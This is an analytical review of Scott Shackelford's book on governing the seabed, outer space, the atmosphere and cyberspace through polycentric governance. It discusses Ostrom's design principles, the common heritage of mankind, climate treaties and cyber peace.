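# Scott Shackelford's "Governing New Frontiers in the Information Age: Toward Cyber Peace"

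## The book and the ideas it builds on

*Governing New Frontiers in the Information Age: Toward Cyber Peace* is a book about how states, companies and other groups manage places that no single country owns, and how lessons from those places can be applied to the internet. Its author, Scott J. Shackelford, teaches business law and ethics at Indiana University. Cambridge University Press published the book in March 2020. It has 516 pages and six chapters in three parts. Part I covers definitions and theory in two chapters. Part II has one chapter each on climate change, the oceans and outer space, and Part III is a single closing chapter called "The Future of Frontiers".

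Shackelford uses "frontiers" to mean the areas that have historically been outside national jurisdiction: the deep seabed, Antarctica, outer space and the atmosphere. Some people add cyberspace. These areas are more often called the "global commons", a term he thinks is not always accurate.

Shackelford (2020) argues that climate change, orbital debris and cyber attacks are collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if everyone acted, but the burden of acting discourages each of them. Large multilateral treaties are giving way to regional and bilateral deals, and existing arrangements often fail to solve these problems. He proposes polycentric governance, in which many overlapping decision-making centres share the work and companies and civil society take part alongside states.

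The book's full text is behind a paywall, but Shackelford has published much of the argument openly. The nearest substitute is his law review article *The Future of Frontiers* (2020), which shares its title with the last chapter and refers readers to the book for a longer version. An earlier article, *On Climate Change and Cyber Attacks* (2016), became chapter 3. His proposal to the publisher, *Cyber War and Peace* (2017), lays out the core claims, and the publisher's chapter summaries outline the theory chapters.

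### From the seabed to the internet

Shackelford first studied collective action problems in Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space, according to a profile by the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog. He came to think that polycentric governance worked there, and then noticed that the internet had similar problems. One of his early articles, *The Tragedy of the Common Heritage of Mankind*, is about property rights over natural resources in the international commons.

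The book grew out of Shackelford's doctoral research at the University of Cambridge. By the time he pitched it in 2017, he had written another book on cyber attacks and was running a programme on cybersecurity and internet governance at Indiana's Ostrom Workshop. The workshop is named after Elinor Ostrom, the political economist and Nobel laureate whose work the book extends, and her husband Vincent. Elinor Ostrom had read an early draft of the proposal and encouraged him. Shackelford belongs to the school whose ideas he applies, which may influence his preference for its answer over the others.

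Shackelford made three claims in the proposal. The first is that polycentric arrangements are often better for shared global resources, because purely national and purely private control both have serious pitfalls. The second is that the common heritage of mankind, a legal idea under which nobody may own such areas and all nations share the benefits, has failed to produce polycentric arrangements. The third is that creating them in a world of several rival powers and fast technical change will take a mix of rules that reinforce one another. He planned seven chapters, but the published book has six, and its title no longer includes "war".

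### Four kinds of goods

Chapter 1, *Governance at the Frontiers of International Relations* (2020), begins with terms from economics. Goods fall into four kinds, depending on whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else and how hard it is to keep people out.

| | Easy to keep users out | Hard to keep users out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use depletes it** | Private good: food, a car, a smart speaker | Common-pool resource: a fishery, a forest, a groundwater basin |
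| **Use does not deplete it** | Club good: a theatre, a members' association | Public good: national defence, a weather forecast |

The answers to both questions are matters of degree, so the categories overlap. In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, Shackelford observes that mixed goods are more common than pure ones, and he finds all four kinds online. An internet-connected refrigerator is a private good. A Reddit community whose moderators decide who may take part is a form of club good. Some people call cybersecurity a public good, like national defence, but Shackelford finds the line between public and private hard to draw because private firms own so much critical infrastructure.

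Sorting goods this way matters because each kind suits a different manager. Markets are good at supplying private goods, and governments usually supply public ones. Common-pool resources are harder to manage because people can use them up and it is hard to stop them. A crowded band of orbit is one example, since it has limited room and it is hard to keep more satellites out.

### The tragedy of the unmanaged commons

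The ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of "the tragedy of the commons" is the standard explanation of how users who each pursue their own interest end up ruining a resource they share.

Suppose ten companies operate satellites in the same band of orbit. Each launch earns its owner 10, but the debris it adds raises the risk of collisions, which costs each of the ten companies 2. The owner gains 8 overall, while the group loses 10 because the total cost is 20.

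A company gains 8 by launching whatever the other nine do, so all ten launch. Each then earns 10 from its own satellite and loses 20 to everyone's debris, which leaves it 10 worse off than if nobody had launched. This happens even though none of the companies is foolish or malicious and all of them can work this out. A company that held back alone would give up its 8 and still lose money to the others' debris.

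Hardin saw government regulation and private property as the two ways out of the tragedy. Brett Frischmann, a scholar of commons governance, argues in Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* that Hardin confused open access, where nobody sets limits, with a commons, where a community shares the resource on terms it sets. Hardin's story is about open access and leaves out what a community can do. That is why Shackelford writes about the tragedy of the *unmanaged* commons. He argues in the proposal that vague law has left parts of the frontiers under open access.

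### Three traditional remedies

In chapter 2, *Managing Cyber Attacks as a Global Collective Action Problem* (2020), Shackelford reviews three traditional ways to manage the problem: privatization, nationalization and common property. The satellite example helps show how each is meant to work and where it has problems.

Privatization gives the resource an owner. If one company owned the whole band of orbit and all the satellites in it, it would bear the full debris cost of 20 from each launch, so it would launch only satellites that earned more than that. But someone must first have the authority to grant title, and no government has that authority in outer space. A 2015 US law recognizes American companies' right to mine asteroids for profit. Shackelford thinks this arguably conflicts with the spirit, if not the letter, of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. He also faults one economic treatment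 of the subject for arguing for property rights without considering politics or law.

Nationalization puts a government in charge, which can then cap or license use. This works only where the government has power. Suppose three of the ten companies are in one country, and that country bans launches. The other seven keep launching, so the three earn nothing and still lose 14 each to the others' debris. The seven are what economists call free riders, because they get cleaner orbits at no cost. In *Do we really want a nationalistic future in space*, published in The Conversation before the book came out, Shackelford expected national control to continue in space and saw some benefit in it, such as accountability. But he worried that national claims make joint work, like clearing debris, harder.

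Under common property, the users hold the resource as a group, agree on limits and enforce them. If the ten companies all promise not to launch, each is 10 better off than before. The promise holds only while they can check on one another and keep out an eleventh company that never signed. A village can often do this, but it is much harder for nearly two hundred states. Shackelford's example of a failed attempt is the common heritage of mankind principle. Rich countries resisted its requirements that they hand over technology and accept a supranational manager.

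### Polycentric governance

Shackelford traces the fourth option to Michael Polanyi's 1951 book *The Logic of Liberty* and credits Vincent and Elinor Ostrom with making the idea testable.

In *Introduction*, Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen quote Vincent Ostrom's three-part definition of a polycentric political system, with a reference to the book. Such a system has many autonomous units that are formally independent of one another, choose to act in ways that take account of the others, and do so through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution.

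The second part distinguishes polycentric governance from fragmentation. Ten space agencies that ignore one another are independent, but they are not a polycentric system. They begin to resemble one if they share tracking data, adjust their launches to each other's plans and take their disputes to a forum they all accept.

Most of the evidence comes from field studies. In the 1970s reformers wanted American cities to merge their many small police departments to save money. The Ostroms and their colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found that the small and medium-sized ones did better on efficiency and cost. Elinor Ostrom then turned to common-pool resources. Shackelford cites field studies of water in California, irrigation in Nepal and forests in Latin America, in which many users cooperated even though the standard theory predicted they would not. Laboratory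 experiments also found that communication helped people cooperate. Players who could not talk to each other took too much from a shared pool, and letting them talk reduced the overuse. Rules that outsiders imposed for the players' own good could even crowd out voluntary cooperation.

This is good evidence against the claim that only a central authority can prevent the tragedy, but weaker evidence about the frontiers. In *The Future of Frontiers*, Shackelford also quotes an earlier definition by Vincent Ostrom, in which the independent parts adjust to one another "within a general system of rules". American police departments have such a system in state law and courts, but in orbit or on the seabed the general rules are often themselves in dispute.

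Shackelford concedes other costs. Polycentric networks can be inefficient, and overlapping authority can end in gridlock.

### Ostrom's eight design principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom asked what long-lasting institutions for managing shared resources have in common. She arrived at eight features, which Shackelford lists in his climate article:

1. Clear boundaries. People know where the resource ends and who may use it.
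2. Proportional costs and benefits. Nobody takes most of the gain while others carry most of the cost.
3. Collective choice. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to make and change them.
4. Monitoring. The users, or people who work for them, check that everyone keeps to the rules.
5. Graduated sanctions. A small or first offence brings a small penalty, and worse ones bring more.
6. Conflict resolution. Users can settle disputes cheaply, close at hand, and in a way that they accept as legitimate.
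7. A right to organize. Outside authorities leave the users at least some room to run their own affairs.
8. Nested enterprises. When the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies fit inside bigger ones. Farmers on one irrigation channel run that channel, and a wider body looks after the river.

In the article, Shackelford calls this list of eight principles the "IAD Framework," which is confusing because Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework is a separate tool. It is a general vocabulary for describing how people make decisions under rules, while the eight principles are findings about which institutions last. Shackelford distinguishes between them in his later work.

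The principles have a problem of scale. Fishers on a lake can see one another's boats, but most of the more than three billion people who were online in March 2016 will never meet. In the climate article, Shackelford grants that Ostrom designed the principles mainly for small resources such as forests and lakes, and that not all of them carry over to climate change or cyber attacks. He goes further in a footnote to *The Future of Frontiers*, writing that neither the principles nor the related frameworks "were meant for global, dynamic environments like the frontiers".

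Shackelford responds by adding three forces that he thinks are reshaping all the frontiers at once. The first is technology. States were content to leave the seabed to all of humanity while nobody could mine it, but the richer ones began to press for pieces of it once mining became possible. The second is scarcity, because growing demand makes remote resources worth the expense of reaching them. The third is multipolar politics, in which several competing powers make it harder to get everyone to agree to a treaty. He links all three to Ostrom's list. New technology, for instance, moves boundaries, which her first principle requires to be clear. In the same footnote, he also mentions other influences, including national security, climate change, monitoring, and how easily the parties can get a dispute settled.

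These additions help explain why the rules at the frontiers keep changing, but they help less with the problem of scale. Unlike Ostrom's list, which describes institutions that work, the three forces describe pressures on institutions, so they do not show whether billions of users can monitor each other. Shackelford judges that most of the eight principles still apply. Studies of irrigation channels and police departments cannot settle whether he is right, so his case depends a good deal on how well the existing arrangements for the climate, the oceans and outer space have worked.

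## What the book draws from climate, the oceans and outer space

Shackelford examines how advancing technology, scarce resources and multipolar politics shape all of his cases. Each of these forces has at least one obvious effect.

Technology is opening the Arctic to shipping. In August 2017 the *Christophe de Margerie*, an icebreaking tanker that carries liquefied gas, sailed from Europe to Asia by the Northern Sea Route, along the Russian coast, without an icebreaker escort. Shackelford mistakenly places the voyage in the Northwest Passage, on the Canadian side, though the BBC report he cites gives the correct route.

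Scarcity pushes states to ration things that nobody used to ration. Geosynchronous orbit, for example, has room for only a limited number of satellites, which circle the Earth once a day and so stay over the same region. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, now coordinates the slots.

Multipolar politics has weakened the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The committee produced the main space treaties when two superpowers could settle most questions between them, and it has lost influence as more states have joined.

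### The common heritage of mankind

The common heritage of mankind was the most ambitious attempt to govern the frontiers as a whole. No universal definition exists, but Shackelford lists five elements that most versions share:

1. Nobody, public or private, may own the area.
2. Representatives of all nations manage its resources together.
3. All nations share the benefits of using those resources.
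4. Only peaceful uses are allowed, with no weapons or military installations.
5. Each generation preserves the area for later ones.

Arvid Pardo, Malta's representative at the United Nations, made the idea famous. In a 1967 speech, as Herber (1991) recounts in *The Common Heritage Principle*, he argued that the deep seabed and its resources were the common heritage of mankind. Companies from rich countries would probably be the first to reach the metals on the ocean floor, and under open access they could keep whatever they brought up. Pardo's principle would give a share in these mines even to a landlocked African state that could never have dug one itself. This suited developing countries, which were organizing at the time to demand a fairer world economy.

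The Moon Treaty of 1979 applied the common heritage of mankind principle to the Moon's resources and called for an international body to manage them once mining became feasible. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applied the principle to the deep seabed and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining there on behalf of all humanity.

Rich countries did not want their mining companies to have to hand over technology, and they did not want to share the proceeds. Above all, in Shackelford's account, they disliked answering to a supranational manager. The United States declined to sign the sea convention. The L5 Society, an American group that wanted people to settle in space, lobbied against the Moon Treaty, and the United States never joined that either. *Common Heritage as Public Trust* (2024) also traces the Moon Treaty's failure to fears about redistribution. Only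 eighteen states had joined the treaty by 2018, none of them a leading space power, and Saudi Arabia has since left.

Shackelford also thinks the principle has done little for the poor. He cites an estimate that put its total benefit to the forty poorest countries at 50 cents per person. The figure is weak evidence, because he dates the study to 1999 but cites a 1988 edition of a textbook in his footnote. Commercial seabed mining had not started by either date, so the figure can only have been a projection.

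### What the 1994 changes gave up

The sea convention was largely inactive until 1994, when states agreed to rewrite its mining rules. The new agreement dropped compulsory technology transfer. It also ended limits on seabed metal production that had protected countries mining the same metals on land, and replaced them with assistance for those countries. Developed countries gained more control over formal decisions. The Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, would have to begin through joint ventures with mining states.

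Poorer countries kept the principle, a modified version of the Authority, and a claim to a share of the benefits. Many countries then ratified the convention, which had 168 parties by 2018, though the United States was still not one of them.

Shackelford concludes that common heritage in its classic form has fallen out of favour, but the 1994 bargain only partly fits that conclusion. He says supranational control was the feature rich countries disliked most, yet the bargain kept the Authority as a supranational manager and dropped compulsory technology transfer. He even calls the Authority a model for governing the frontiers. It seems most states would accept an international manager if they didn't have to hand over their technology.

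Legal scholars disagree about how relevant the common heritage of mankind principle still is. In *The Common Heritage of Mankind*, from The Wealth of the Commons, Prue Taylor writes that some consider it out of fashion, while others regard it as a general principle of international law with lasting significance. *Common Heritage as Public Trust* treats the principle as still viable.

### Sustainable development as a successor

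Shackelford wants to keep the purpose of common heritage without the parts that rich countries rejected. He proposes sustainable development, which the UN's 1987 Brundtland Report defined as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs.

Shackelford bases his case partly on a comparison between common heritage and the principles of sustainable development in the 2002 New Delhi Declaration of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners. The principles include fairness between generations, environmental sustainability and broad political participation, and he finds that they largely match the elements of common heritage. They leave out the ban on ownership and peaceful use, though he thinks peaceful use can be read into the text.

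Sustainable development also suits a polycentric system, because a city, a company or a regional council can adopt it without waiting for a world authority. It is already part of the Arctic Council's mandate.

Shackelford proposes leasing sites on the Moon instead of granting ownership. A company could buy an exclusive right to a site for a set period and could sell that right, with part of the profits going to people in need. He also suggests replacing compulsory technology transfer with innovation centres, shared research facilities that the United States and the European Union have supported for climate technology.

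Shackelford admits that sustainable development is vague too, and that vagueness helped to defeat common heritage. A bigger difficulty is that sustainable development drops the claim on the proceeds that common heritage gave poor countries, at least on paper. A state that endorses sustainable development agrees to weigh the needs of others, but it doesn't owe anyone a share of the nickel it mines. The lunar leases would restore some of that claim. But someone would have to grant them, collect the money and pay it out, which is much the same job the Seabed Authority has on the ocean floor, so his alternative to supranational control would still need a good deal of it.

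### Climate: pledges before the treaty

The atmosphere can absorb only so much greenhouse gas before the climate becomes dangerous. Shackelford borrows the writer Peter Barnes's comparison of the atmosphere to a parking garage. Once the garage is full, nobody else can park, so the main question is who gets the spaces.

Shackelford begins with ozone depletion, a problem related to climate change that governments have dealt with successfully. In 1985 three British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the ozone. By 2009 it had become the first UN treaty to be universally ratified, and CFCs were down by 98 percent.

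Shackelford attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to its circumstances. The science was clear, and a growing ozone hole was easy to grasp. A few industries in a handful of countries made the chemicals responsible, and they had a substitute. The superpowers were also cooperating as the Cold War ended. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from nearly every industry in every country, and no single substitute exists. He puts the protocol's lifetime cost to the United States at roughly $21 billion, while many climate plans include a fund of more than $100 billion a year. His three forces are most useful here because he can compare two problems that they affected to different degrees.

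The first climate treaty was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which 154 countries signed in 1992. It set a voluntary goal of returning emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and many countries missed it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required only developed countries to cut emissions, by an average of 5.2 percent below 1990 levels by 2012. The United States did not join, and by 2006 China, which had no target under Kyoto, had overtaken it as the largest emitter.

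In December 2009, delegations from 192 countries met in Copenhagen to agree on the next steps on climate change. A few of them blocked progress for several days, and the meeting ended with a last-minute accord that was based on voluntary pledges and satisfied almost nobody.

Governments took a different approach to preparing for the 2015 Paris conference. In November 2014 the United States and China, which together produced over 40 percent of the world's emissions, jointly announced their targets. The United States would cut emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The European Union, Mexico and others followed with pledges. The negotiators in Paris therefore needed a framework for promises that countries were already making, rather than a decision on how much each would cut. The framework that 195 countries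 agreed on asked all of them to act, unlike Kyoto.

Shackelford concludes that small groups can move first and get the rest to follow. To see why this can work, suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten countries and that cutting a tonne of emissions costs the country that does it 10 but saves each of the ten 4 in damage. No country gains by cutting alone, since it would pay 10 to save itself 4. If three countries agree to cut a tonne each, each pays 10 and avoids 12 in damage, leaving it 2 better off. The other seven also avoid 12 each but pay nothing.

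The method is weak because outsiders have little reason to join, and a member that broke its promise would save 10 and lose only 4. A small group can start this way, but it needs monitoring to keep members to their promises and some further incentive to attract new ones.

The Paris Agreement is good evidence that pledges can get countries to take part, but much weaker evidence that they reduce emissions. Climate Action Tracker, a research group, judged before the Paris conference that the world would still pass 2°C of warming if the remaining pledges were like the early ones. Shackelford argues that a flawed start is better than waiting for a consensus that may come too late or never.

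Events since then partly support his view, because a system of separate pledges can evidently survive the loss of a very large member. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That same month, the Trump administration said it would also leave the 1992 convention. No other country had left the agreement by then, and a number of American states and cities kept their own climate targets.

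But a government that sets its own target can also drop it, and the Paris Agreement has no penalty for doing so. The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if countries fully carried out their pledges. That is lower than forecasts made at the time of the Paris conference, but it still misses the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C.

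### The oceans: shrinking commons and a small council

Chapter 4 of the 2020 book, "Was Selden Right?", takes its title from John Selden, a seventeenth-century English jurist who argued that states could own parts of the sea. His Dutch contemporary Hugo Grotius held that the sea was open to everyone. Shackelford examines how far states have since moved toward Selden's view.

Under the sea convention, a coastal state controls the resources of its continental shelf out to at least 200 nautical miles. If the edge of the continent extends farther under water, Article 76 lets the state claim more. The common heritage area begins where these national shelves end, so every successful claim makes it smaller.

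An earlier article, *Was Selden Right?* (2010), is about whether vague rules like Article 76 encourage peaceful and sustainable use of offshore resources. The drafters of Article 76 knew it was ambiguous. A panel of experts, the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, reviews the geological evidence for each claim and makes recommendations. Shackelford worries that the commission has too few resources for its caseload.

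He nevertheless credits the Commission with helping to avoid conflicts over the shelf. Research on the Arctic partly supports him. Østhagen and Schofield (2021), in *The Arctic Ocean Boundaries and Disputes*, found that the Arctic coastal states mostly keep to international law in their maritime claims and have settled many overlaps by agreement. They found more uncertainty about the shelf beyond 200 miles, where the Commission does its work. Shackelford cites the South China Sea as a place where overlapping claims have held back regulation.

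The lesson Shackelford takes from the sea is based on the Arctic Council. Its members are the eight states with Arctic territory, and organizations of indigenous peoples also take part. He calls the council's method "minilateral norm building", which means a few states with a common interest work out standards that others may later adopt. He wants similar councils elsewhere, and in 2013 he proposed one for the South China Sea.

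After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Council's other seven members suspended their participation. They later restarted some projects without Russia, and in 2024 the working groups resumed meeting online, with Russia taking part. Technical cooperation has proved fairly durable, but the other seven cannot do much about the region as a whole without Russia, which has about half of the Arctic Ocean's coastline. A small club may be easier to form than a global treaty, but a dispute with one important member can damage it more.

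The high seas treaty counts against Shackelford's earlier claims that global treaties are losing ground to smaller deals and that the common heritage of humankind is a fading idea. UN members adopted the treaty in June 2023, after nearly two decades of talks, and it came into force in January 2026. It provides for protected areas in waters beyond national control and for sharing the benefits of genetic material from marine life, and it lists common heritage among its guiding principles. However, it leaves existing fishing and shipping bodies in place, as a polycentric system would.

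Events on the seabed have closely followed his diagnosis. In December 2023 the United States announced the outer limits of its extended continental shelf, about one million square kilometres, though it is not a party to the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Within a week, The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, applied for a permit through its American subsidiary. The Seabed Authority objected that only it may authorize mining there.

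Shackelford cited that same 1980 law as one that brought the common heritage principle into American law. As he expected, better machines and demand for minerals are now pushing a powerful state towards taking what it can reach. The Authority cannot stop a country that never joined, so it is a weaker model than he hoped.

### Outer space: debris, weapons and a code that failed

Shackelford opens an article with the story of Lottie Williams, the only person known to have been struck by space junk. In January 1997 a piece of a rocket hit her lightly on the shoulder, without injuring her, while she was walking in a park in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The greater danger is in orbit, where even small fragments move fast enough to wreck a satellite. Shackelford put the number of pieces at more than 500,000. The European Space Agency estimated in 2025 that there were over 1.2 million pieces larger than a centimetre.

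A missile that destroys a satellite adds thousands of fragments to the debris in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space and from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. It does not ban other weapons there or require anyone to clean up debris. Later treaties deal with rescuing astronauts, paying for damage and registering launches.

No binding agreement on debris has followed. The UN has guidelines for limiting debris, and Shackelford wants states to make them compulsory. Talks on space weapons have stalled in the Conference on Disarmament. In The Conversation, he pointed to American plans for a unified space command and China's lunar landing as signs that national rivalry was straining the ban on claiming territory.

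Some narrower arrangements do work, including the sharing of orbital slots and a US-Australian partnership to track objects in space. Shackelford describes space governance as a whole as polycentric, and quotes an account that calls its rules "partly overlapping, often unco-ordinated, and sometimes contradictory". This is an odd choice, because rules that are often uncoordinated sound more like the fragmentation that Vincent Ostrom's definition of polycentricity excludes.

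Chapter 5, *Governing the Final Frontier* (2020), uses the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities as a model of good practice. The European Union proposed this voluntary code in 2008. States that signed up would have promised to avoid creating long-lived debris and to notify one another about risky manoeuvres. It never took effect. Talks in New York collapsed in July 2015, partly because some states objected that the Europeans had drafted it outside the UN. The code's rules may still be sensible, but its history doesn't show that other states will accept rules written by a small group.

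Other scholars also recommend polycentric governance for space. Tepper (2022) argues that debris, militarization and the use of space resources are insufficiently addressed, and that accepting a polycentric model is the only way past the gridlock. Lambach and Wesel, in *Tackling the Space Debris Problem*, apply Elinor Ostrom's research to debris and propose a polycentric system as the more politically feasible choice. Both works support the idea by arguing that it would work, but they offer little evidence of results.

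Since the book was published, countries have responded to anti-satellite missile tests in a way close to the process Shackelford recommends, in which one state makes a pledge and others build on it. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April the United States pledged not to conduct such tests, and more than thirty other countries have made the same commitment. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9.

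Four countries have destroyed satellites in such tests, however, and three of them have not made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Most of the countries that made the pledge had no anti-satellite weapons. In April 2024 Russia also vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

National regulation has done better on ordinary debris. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission required satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing their missions, compared with twenty-five under the usual international guideline. The rule also covers foreign operators that want to serve American customers. It works because those companies need access to the American market, but no regulator has comparable leverage over another country's missiles.

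## How the book applies those lessons to cyberspace

### A commons with owners

Shackelford treats the internet as a frontier, but it differs from the high seas and the Moon because somebody owns nearly every cable and server that carries its traffic. Most of the owners are private companies, and each piece of equipment sits in a country whose government can regulate it. Shackelford quotes the scholar Seymour Goodman on this point: "Cyberspace comes to ground somewhere." Several dozen governments also filter the traffic that reaches their citizens.

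Many officials call cyberspace a commons anyway. The US Department of Defense lists it alongside outer space, international waters and international airspace, and Japan takes the same view. They have some reason to, since anyone may use TCP/IP, the common rules by which computers exchange data, and a single message often crosses networks with several owners.

Shackelford settles on the term "pseudo commons" for cyberspace, building on the political scientist Joseph Nye's phrase "imperfect commons". He means a shared global infrastructure whose parts belong to public and private bodies, all of them subject to national and international law. He also describes cyberspace as a network of clubs, because it is available to some people but not all.

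A tragedy of the commons requires a resource that people can overuse, and Shackelford gives two examples of overuse in cyberspace. The first is a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send requests to one website at once, so the site has no capacity left for real visitors and may crash. The second is "information pollution," such as spam, which takes up limited bandwidth.

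Spam fits Hardin's story well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million messages cost the sender $100 and bring in $150. The sender earns $50. If each recipient takes one second to delete the message, together they lose about 278 hours. Every other sender has the same incentive, so inboxes fill up.

Denial-of-service attacks fit the tragedy of the commons badly. Fishers who empty a lake harm themselves as a side effect of catching fish, but the attacker wants the website to crash. The lost capacity usually belongs to one company and comes back when the attack stops, so the attack is more like blocking a shop's door than overfishing. Elinor Ostrom's design principles help people who would all gain from restraint, and an attacker who profits from the damage would not.

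Trust may be a better candidate for the shared resource. Shackelford cites Roger Hurwitz, who argued that public trust is a more important common-pool resource than bandwidth. Each online fraud makes people a little warier of honest banks and shops, and the fraudster bears almost none of that loss.

Policing has a similar problem, which Shackelford compares to climate change. Cyber attacks do much of their damage in a few countries, while other countries become havens for the criminals. A haven's government would have to pay for the arrests, but foreigners would get most of the benefit.

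### Four kinds of conflict

Shackelford divides cyber conflict into crime, espionage, war and terrorism, and argues that these categories are becoming harder to tell apart. The labels matter because they lead to different responses. Police investigate a crime and may ask another country to hand over a suspect, while a state under armed attack may use force in self-defence.

In *At Light Speed*, Brenner (2007) separated two questions a victim has to answer: what kind of attack this is and who is responsible. States have traditionally treated crime and terrorism as internal threats and war as an external one. Brenner argued that computer technology makes both kinds of threat harder to identify and respond to.

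The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how hard it can be to classify a cyberattack. The attackers locked computers around the world and demanded payment in Bitcoin, as ordinary criminals might. The attack also disrupted British hospitals, and the American and British governments later blamed North Korea. It was extortion, apparently by a state, with effects that people might expect from terrorism. Espionage and war overlap in a similar way. An intruder who can copy a power company's files may also be able to shut down its equipment, and the company cannot tell which the intruder intends.

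*Paradigms for Addressing Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) finds no clear line between cybercrime and cyberwar and reports that American policy has applied both a law enforcement model and an armed conflict model to cyberattacks.

Shackelford (2013) argued in *Toward Cyber Peace* that talk of war can oversimplify cyber attacks and draw attention away from the full range of threats, so he wants a goal that also covers crime and spying. But a programme that broad may be harder to agree on, because most governments want help catching thieves, while the powerful ones spy on each other and intend to continue.

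### Cyber peace and its four pillars

The term "cyber peace" was in use by 2005 and became more common after a December 2008 meeting at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences. The German diplomat Henning Wegener gave an early definition of it as a "wholesome state of tranquility", without disorder or violence. Shackelford considers that unlikely, at least in the near term. He borrows a distinction from peace studies between negative peace, which is only the absence of violence, and positive peace, which also requires fair and lasting institutions. His more modest aim is to bring the risks of cyber conflict, crime and espionage down to the level of other business and national security risks.

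Shackelford and colleagues define positive cyber peace as a polycentric system that does four things:

1. It respects human rights and freedoms.
2. It spreads internet access, along with good security practices.
3. It strengthens governance by getting companies, civil society and technical bodies to work with states.
4. It promotes stability and, with it, sustainable development.

Shackelford's earlier definitions include versions of the first three, and he added the fourth later. In *Exploring the Meaning of Cyber Peace*, Shackelford (2014) also looked for a middle ground between internet freedom and internet sovereignty (each state's control over its own part of the network).

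Renée Marlin-Bennett (2022), writing in *Cyber Peace*, a book Shackelford co-edited, objects that people use the term "cyber peace" for inconsistent things. Some mean a condition, such as a safe zone within cyberspace or the online part of world peace. Others mean a set of practices, such as teaching children to talk safely across borders or defending networks against attack. She places Shackelford's early work in a third group, which treats cyber peace as a condition that emerges from many good practices.

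Marlin-Bennett finds that the pillars are different kinds of things too. Human rights are abstractions that governments put into law, internet access is the spread of a technology, and multi-stakeholder collaboration is a preference for one form of governance. She also doubts that stability amounts to peace, since a country with excellent defences may keep its networks running through constant attacks and still not be at peace.

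In the editors' introduction, Shackelford and colleagues summarize her objection and partly concede it, granting that the term "escapes easy definition". They describe cyber peace as an unending process of managing risk. They also cite Johan Galtung, a founder of peace studies, who thought a universal definition of peace was unrealistic and that researchers should look for one most people could accept.

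That is a reasonable defence of a political slogan, which can be useful even when vague. But a vague term is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether cyber peace is getting closer, or which pillar should take priority when two conflict. For example, a government can run a very stable network while censoring its citizens.

The definition is also circular, because it makes a polycentric system part of what cyber peace means. If a single UN agency ended all cyber attacks, the result would not count as cyber peace. To test whether polycentric governance works, researchers need a separate measure, such as the number of attacks or the losses from them.

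### Comparing the regimes

Shackelford attempts a broader test in *The Future of Frontiers*, where he compares how well the regimes for the different frontiers work. He adapts and updates a table by the political scientist John Vogler, which covers seventeen agreements. For each one he records the number of parties, how many ratifications it needed to take effect, how long that took, how states can amend it, and whether they may enter reservations. A reservation is a state's declaration that it will not be bound by a particular clause. These are some of his figures, as of August 2018:

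| Agreement | Subject | Parties | Months from signature to taking effect | Reservations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Oceans | 168 | 143 | No |
| MARPOL Convention | Pollution from ships | 157 | 119 | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | Outer space | 107 | 8 | Yes |
| Moon Treaty | The Moon | 18 | 55 | No |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone | 197 | 15 | No |
| Paris Agreement | Climate | 197 | 11 | No |
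| Budapest Convention | Cybercrime | 61 | 31 | Yes |

Shackelford rates the law of the sea as arguably the most effective multilateral regime for a classic commons, citing the wide ratification of the sea convention since 1994, the growing acceptance of the Seabed Authority and the work of the continental shelf commission. Tankers also spill far less oil than they did in the 1970s, although overfishing and farm runoff continue. He considers the space regime better than nothing but stalled since the Moon Treaty. He sees "some resilience" in the climate regime, where the Montreal Protocol is a clear success but emissions cuts are still too small.

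Shackelford thinks there is too little data to compare cyberspace with the other frontiers. He counts several things in its favour, including the growth of the Budapest Convention, the rarity of cyber terrorism, the absence of "pure" cyber wars and TCP/IP's ability to support billions of users. On the negative side, he cites losses from cybercrime of more than $450 billion a year as of 2017 and the spread of state-sponsored attacks.

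Some of the book's details are unreliable. Shackelford writes that all the ocean treaties in his survey allow reservations, and he treats this as a weakness compared with space law. But his table correctly shows that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars them. The Paris Agreement has never had more than 195 parties.

A more serious difficulty is that the table's columns describe how states accepted each treaty, not whether the problem got smaller. Kyoto had 192 parties and allowed no reservations, but global emissions kept rising. The sea convention took longer to come into effect than any other agreement in the table, yet it belongs to the regime Shackelford rates highest. The Moon Treaty is strict about reservations but has hardly any members. His ratings therefore depend mostly on his own judgement of each case.

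The comparison cannot show that polycentric governance causes better results, because none of the columns measures how polycentric a regime is. If anything, the ranking suggests the opposite, since the sea convention and the Montreal Protocol are both global treaties that states negotiated through the UN, although Shackelford adds that bodies like the Arctic Council supplement the sea convention. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because ozone was an easier problem than climate change. There is also only one atmosphere and one internet, so researchers cannot compare similar cases as the Ostroms did with police departments in similar neighbourhoods.

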